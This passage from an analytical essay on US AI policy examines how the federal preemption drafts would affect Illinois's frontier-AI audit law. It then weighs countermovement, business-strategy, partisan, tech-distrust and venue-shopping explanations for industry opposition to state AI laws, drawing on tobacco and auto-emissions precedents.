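| Enforcement | Federal and participating state attorneys general; up to $1 million per violation per day | The same, plus emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce | — |
| Ceiling or floor | Ceiling on laws that specifically regulate model development | Ceiling on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting | Floor |
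| Duration | Preemption and audits expire after three years | No expiry date | — |

### What would happen to Illinois's audit

Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028. Suppose that Congress had enacted one of the three versions on December 31, 2026.

Under the June draft, Illinois probably could not have required its audit in 2028 or 2029, at least not the parts covering testing and other work before deployment. Companies would instead have had federal audits twice a year, on a broader question. The federal audits and the preemption would both have lapsed at the end of 2029, so Illinois could probably have started enforcing its own requirement in 2030.

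The July bill would permanently block the Illinois audit, unless a court accepted the argument about the word "new". This would make little difference to most of the best-known developers, because they would undergo a nearly identical federal audit by the end of 2027. The very large ones would also face the adequacy assessment. Illinois's attorney general could receive the redacted reports and sue over violations.

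But some companies would avoid audits entirely. Illinois's law would cover a frontier developer that has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over three years, because its revenue is above $500 million, but the federal audit requirement would not, because it has spent less than $1 billion. Under the July bill, nobody could require this company to hire an auditor, because the preemption applies to all AI developers, including those exempt from the federal audit rules.

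Under the November revisions, Illinois could audit that company. It is less clear that the Illinois audit is stricter for a larger developer that already has a federal audit, since the two are so similar. Courts might never have to decide this, because Illinois exempts developers that meet an equivalent federal standard, which would probably let the largest companies satisfy both governments with one audit.

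### A second House bill and a Senate committee

Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah have outlined a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act. Members of both parties can support an outline more easily than a full text, because the worst disagreements tend to be over the exact wording of the clause on state law. The Obernolte–Trahan clause went through three versions in less than six months.

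Senators disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI. The dispute is partly about which senators write the rules. Cruz drafted the Senate moratorium as chair of the Commerce Committee, while other committees handle subjects such as copyright and defense. A select committee could bring these subjects together.

The effect of an AI committee would depend on the powers the Senate gave it. The Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the Senate floor, but the Special Committee on Aging can only investigate and make recommendations. If an AI committee resembled the one on aging, the Commerce Committee could still write or block a preemption bill. An AI committee with powers like the intelligence committee's could take over that role, and the choice of its members would matter a great deal.

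A dedicated committee would give senators time to learn a difficult subject, and it could write a bill covering both safety and preemption without sending parts of it to rival chairs. But a committee devoted to one industry could become too favorable to it, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Commerce will have a Democratic chair from January 2027, so senators who wanted to take AI away from Commerce while Cruz chaired it may soon prefer to leave it there.

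### The last weeks of the session

None of these bills was close to passing. In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to two committees. By the end of November Congress had not enacted any law preempting state AI rules.

Supporters of preemption could still try to attach it to a must-pass bill in December, as they did in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's late-November list of the year's main federal efforts to override state laws included no such attempt. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

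The new Democratic majority will then face Trump's veto. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this favors a light federal law, because many new members want heavy regulation and the president does not. That is possible, but Democrats can also wait, since the three state frontier laws will remain in force if no bill passes. Companies that want a uniform national standard therefore have more reason to hurry than the members who want strict rules.

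## Explanations that do not need a countermovement

Industries were asking for a single rule from a higher level of government long before anyone tried to regulate AI. This is a problem for the countermovement account, which holds that opponents of state AI laws organized because AI safety advocates had begun to win, and then followed them from arena to arena. Ordinary business strategy could have produced much the same sequence, as could party politics, public distrust of technology companies, or trial and error. Apparently nobody has published a study applying countermovement or venue-shopping theory to American AI policy, so much of the evidence for comparing these explanations comes from other disputes.

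### What tobacco companies and carmakers did

Tobacco companies had little influence over the city councils that passed many of the early limits on smoking in public, but much more over state legislatures, so they asked the legislatures to forbid local rules. *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption* (Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, 2017) quotes Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the industry's Tobacco Institute, as saying, "We could never win at the local level." Crawford said the companies' first choice was a federal law and their second a state one. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights campaigns against smoking and chose quotations that suited its case, but the legislative record supports its account. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) counted 18 states that blocked at least some local smoking rules at the end of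 2001.

Opponents of state AI laws organized soon after safety advocates' first successes, but this timing is weak evidence of a countermovement. Mowery and colleagues noted that tobacco companies and their allies often introduced preemption bills shortly after the first towns in a state had adopted or considered an ordinance. A countermovement would behave the same way, but the companies had tried and failed to start one among smokers, and they won preemption in many states anyway.

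*Preemption in Tobacco Control* describes four methods the companies used, and opponents of state AI laws have used something close to each.

| Tobacco companies | Closest equivalent in the AI dispute |
|---|---|
| Front groups | American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, campaigned against the RAISE Act |
| Lobbying of key policymakers | Meta and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for the moratorium |
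| Preemption clauses inserted into other bills | The 2025 budget bill, then the attempt on the defense bill |
| Legal threats and lawsuits | xAI sued California, Colorado and Minnesota |

The first row is the loosest match, because a front group conceals its backers, whereas reporters knew who was behind American Innovators Network. The tobacco companies were also much more successful, winning smoking preemption laws in 25 states. Only ten of those states have fully repealed them, after an average of 11 years.

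The soda industry even won a 12-year moratorium on new local soda taxes in California. According to *Addressing NCDs*, it spent $7 million on a ballot initiative that would have made it much harder for cities to raise any tax, then dropped the initiative when legislators agreed to the moratorium. Supporters of the AI moratorium had no comparable threat ready in June 2025. Leading the Future, which could threaten legislators with attack ads, launched two months later.

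The closest federal precedent is the regulation of car exhaust. California adopted tailpipe standards in 1966, meant to cut some pollutants from new cars by as much as 80%, according to the Harvard Law Review. Carmakers worried about having to design vehicles to two standards. The next year John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, proposed that federal rules override California's, while George Murphy, a Republican senator from California, wanted a waiver for the state. Stanford University's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle* recounts how a House committee removed the waiver and the full House overwhelmingly restored it. Congress preempted every other state's standards and let California keep its own.

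The carmakers had a stronger argument against a patchwork of state rules than AI developers do. Building every car to California's standard would have made each one more expensive, whereas a developer writes one safety framework no matter how many customers it has.

DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and form of federal regulation* calls this pattern "defensive preemption". When state laws multiply and conflict, companies ask Congress for a federal ceiling. State laws can also lead supporters of regulation to turn to Congress, because a few states cannot solve a national problem by themselves. DeShazo and Freeman thought the two demands were converging on climate change and that Congress would probably soon pass a cap-and-trade law for emissions. The House passed one in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The FRONTIER Act came out of a similar convergence and could also fail to become law.

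Carlson (2008), in *Iterative Federalism and Climate Change*, objects that industry pressure is only part of the explanation, because federal law can also promote state regulation. California could write greenhouse gas rules for cars because Congress had given it a special role decades earlier, and the state and federal governments had since gone through at least nine rounds of emissions standards. Congress gave no state such a role in AI, although SB 1047 borrowed its computing threshold from President Biden's order. Carlson explains where some state laws come from, but not why companies fight them.

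If business strategy explains the AI dispute, a company's position should depend on what a law would cost it. OpenAI fits this well because it opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois law, which mostly required things OpenAI already did. Andreessen Horowitz fits less well, since it paid for a campaign against the RAISE Act even though few startups train models large enough for that law to cover. The firm may have been thinking about whether its startups could later train such models, or about future laws.

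The best test would be whether the opposition continued after Congress passed a federal standard that the largest developers could accept. A business campaign should then wind down, because the companies would have what they wanted. A countermovement would probably keep fighting, since it objects to the regulation itself.

### Party control

Politicians often defend the authority of whichever level of government their party controls. Since January 2025 Republicans have controlled Congress and the White House, while states with Democratic governors enacted all three frontier laws. Republicans would naturally want the federal government to decide, and Democrats would defend the states' authority.

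There is good evidence that interest groups consider party control when choosing where to lobby. *Lobbying venue selection under separation of powers and resource constraints* (Gause and Lorenz, 2024) examined more than a million lobbying disclosures filed between 2008 and 2016. Groups with few lobbyists tended to lobby whichever branch their partisan allies controlled, Congress or the executive, while groups with many lobbyists more often lobbied both, regardless of party control. The disclosures cover only federal lobbying, so they can't show whether groups choose between Washington and the states in the same way.

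Party explains the Democratic side of the moratorium fight, where apparently all 47 senators were opposed. It doesn't explain why 17 Republican governors opposed a measure that their party's congressional leaders wanted, why Governor Polis, a Democrat, asked a Republican Congress to override a law he had signed, or why eight House Democrats from California intervened against SB 1047. Local interests mattered more than party in the 1967 emissions fight, when Murphy and Governor Ronald Reagan, both Republicans, defended California's rules against a Democrat from the carmakers' home state.

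A better version of this explanation is that officials protect the powers of their own office. Governors lose authority under federal preemption whichever party runs Congress, so Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had reason to object even to her own party's plan. But this does not explain Senators Blackburn and Hawley, federal officials who voted against federal power, or Polis, who was willing to give up some of his state's power.

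A harder test of the explanation will come when one party next replaces the other in both Congress and the White House. If Democrats then wanted a ceiling on state laws, and Republicans who had supported preemption began defending states' rights, party control would look like the main cause. The new Congress in January can't provide this test because President Trump will still have the veto.

### Distrust of technology companies

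AI safety advocates may have been a small, incidental part of a broad backlash against technology companies. Child-safety groups, musicians, unions and conservative broadcasters all had grievances against the companies, and most of them said little about catastrophic risk. Adam Thierer, who supported the moratorium, thought such animosity had defeated it.

This is probably the best explanation of why the moratorium failed. The votes that mattered came from Republicans such as Blackburn, and the safety groups had little influence over them. Still, the vote was close until the last day, and a small group can affect a close vote by finding a flaw that others then cite. Lawyers at LawAI published an analysis of the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause the evening before the wider coalition objected to it.

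Distrust explains the frontier laws much less well. Voters ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues, and they were not asking for quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Those provisions came from specialists, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice helped sponsor the first bill.

The behavior of the laws' opponents is mixed evidence on whether the industry was worried about a general backlash. Trump's order exempted child-safety laws from its proposed preemption, and Leading the Future made the sponsor of a frontier law its top target. If the industry was worried about a general backlash, it is odd that its allies conceded the popular laws and attacked ones that few voters had heard of. They may have attacked where they expected the least resistance. But xAI sued over laws on algorithmic discrimination and fake nude images, and did not challenge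 the frontier laws.

One could separate the two explanations by comparing states where people distrust technology companies equally but only some have an active safety campaign. The countermovement account predicts more opposition money where safety advocates are winning. If distrust were the cause, the money should arrive in both kinds of state. Meta's committee spent heavily on state-level races in Texas, which has no frontier law. This supports the distrust explanation, but it also fits ordinary business strategy, since Texas has a large legislature whose members might regulate Meta.

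### Trial and error

All these explanations depend on groups knowing fairly well where they will do best. Pralle doubted that, and later researchers have looked more closely at how groups choose.

*The Adaptive Venue Shopping Framework* (Ley and Weber, 2015) compares two campaigns against the burning of grass fields, one in northern Idaho and one in eastern Washington. Farmers there grow bluegrass seed and burn the stubble after harvest, which sends smoke into Spokane and Coeur d'Alene. The neighboring areas have similar politics and culture, but campaigners with the same goal went to different arenas. Ley and Weber interviewed 35 people, including farmers, officials, campaigners and lawyers, and read newspapers, newsletters and records of public meetings.

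In Idaho, a group called Safe Air for Everyone had about 400 members and little influence over a legislature dominated by farming, mining and forestry, but it had volunteer lawyers. In 2002 it sued growers who burned their fields, arguing in federal court that the stubble was hazardous waste, and lost. But the case put evidence of health harms on the public record, and during the appeal the group met environmental lawyers who helped it discover that the state's clean-air plan did not list field burning as a permitted source of pollution. The legislature hurriedly amended the plan and the Environmental Protection Agency approved the change, but a federal appeals court held the approval unlawful. In 2008 the two sides agreed to move regulation of burning from the state's agriculture department to its environmental agency.

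The Washington campaigners started with even less, so they joined a voluntary summit with the growers, which lasted five years and achieved almost nothing. In 1995 the growers quietly persuaded the legislature to weaken the local air authority. The public backlash produced a new group, Save Our Summers, which took its case to the local authority and the state's Department of Ecology at the same time. The local board voted 3–2 to phase out burning over seven years. The growers asked the department to overturn the decision, but the department sided with the board and ended bluegrass burning statewide in 1998.

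Ley and Weber conclude that new groups choose an arena by weighing their own resources, their opponents' strength and how open each arena is. The groups often misjudge these things, then use what they have learned to choose again. This makes them more deliberate than in Pralle's account.

Two cases can't establish a general rule, and Ley and Weber present their findings as hypotheses for others to test. Both campaigns also succeeded in the end, and a group that ran out of money after its first bad choice would look much less adaptive. The Washington case does not rule out the countermovement account, because trial and error can happen in a contest between two organized sides, and Save Our Summers formed in direct response to its opponents' victory in the legislature.

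*Vested Interests, Venue Shopping, and Policy Stability* (Ley, 2016), a follow-up study on Oregon, found that a powerful farm group had long kept the dispute over field burning in a legislature it dominated. Newer groups still won concessions by threatening to take the dispute to another arena. A record of which groups went to which arena would miss such threats, in AI policy as in Oregon.

*Lobbying Across Venues* (Jourdain, Hug and Varone, 2017) traced lobbying through four California policymaking processes, covering the legislature, the executive branch, the courts and ballot initiatives. Groups that had lost in one arena were more likely than the winners to mobilize again when the issue moved to another. This supports the idea that losers look for another chance, but they may not have moved the issue themselves. A statute often goes from the legislature to an agency whether or not anyone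 has lost, and the losers can follow it there.

Public interest groups were more likely than business groups to appear in several arenas. Varone, Gava and colleagues (2018) found the same difference in *Interest groups as multi-venue players*, which compared California with Switzerland on stem cell research, railways and renewable energy. Only 1% of the California groups were active in more than two arenas.

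The AI industry looks unusual by this standard, since it has fought in statehouses, Congress, the courts and elections. But different companies often fought in different arenas. xAI sued, Meta spent money on state races, and Andreessen Horowitz put much of its effort into Congress. This resembles the specialization in these studies more than a single coordinated campaign, although wealthy companies can also afford to work in several arenas at once, as Gause and Lorenz would expect.

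*Shopping in the political arena* reports the finding that is hardest to reconcile with the countermovement account, which comes from a survey of charter school advocates in three states. Ideological agreement with lawmakers mattered, but most advocates were also drawn to any arena already working on their issue. Two opponents may therefore both lobby in Albany because a bill is pending there, without either having followed the other.

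Learning is easiest to tell apart from rivalry when a group changes course though its opponents have done nothing new. Such cases are rare in the AI dispute, because when one side has failed, the other has usually succeeded. The White House's reuse of Senator Cruz's broadband condition is a fairly clear example of learning. The Senate had removed the provision containing that condition from the budget bill, and the White House then tried the condition in an executive order. But officials drafted the order before the attempt to use the defense bill had failed, so they were not just trying one arena after another.

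### Are accelerationists a movement?

A countermovement has to be a social movement, which the sociologist Mario Diani defined in 1992 as an informal network of people and groups who share an identity and are engaged in a political or cultural conflict. This is a useful standard, and a fairly easy one for accelerationists to meet, because it does not require street protests or a large membership.

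Effective accelerationism meets this definition reasonably well. It began online among people who posted under pseudonyms and added "e/acc" to their usernames. They saw those who wanted to slow AI down as a shared enemy. Marc Andreessen's 2023 manifesto listed one of their best-known accounts, Beff Jezos, among its "patron saints", which connects the online network to his venture capital firm, which later lobbied against state laws. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) cites an article from The Information, a technology news outlet, that calls it "the Pro-AI Movement Taking Over Silicon Valley". It can be a movement even if its members stand to gain money, since labor unions are part of a movement and want higher wages.

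The case against a countermovement is that Leading the Future, Meta's committees and TechNet did the political work, and these are formal organizations funded by companies and investors. They have professional staff where a movement would have volunteers, and they mostly avoid the accelerationist label. Steve Bannon's listeners apparently contacted senators in large numbers to oppose the moratorium, but nobody reported a comparable surge of ordinary people asking Congress to save it.

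Academic writing on AI tends to describe accelerationism as a set of ideas. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats it as an ideology that influences AI development, and criticizes its faith in markets more than its faith in technology. Lobbyists can sincerely believe what they say, so this description is compatible with either view.

On balance, effective accelerationism looks like a small cultural movement, while the campaign against state AI laws looks like an industry lobby that shares some of that movement's ideas. The strongest evidence against this judgment would be local groups of volunteers, or many small donors with no financial stake in AI, working to defeat safety bills.

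AI safety advocates also don't fit Diani's definition of a social movement neatly. *Whose Safety?* (2026), citing earlier work by Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a network of researchers with shared methods, a common concern about catastrophic risk and overlapping funders. Anthropic's money also makes it harder to separate a safety movement from the AI industry. But Encode started as a youth organization, and safety advocates have a recognizable public identity, so they come closer to Diani's definition than the groups lobbying against them.
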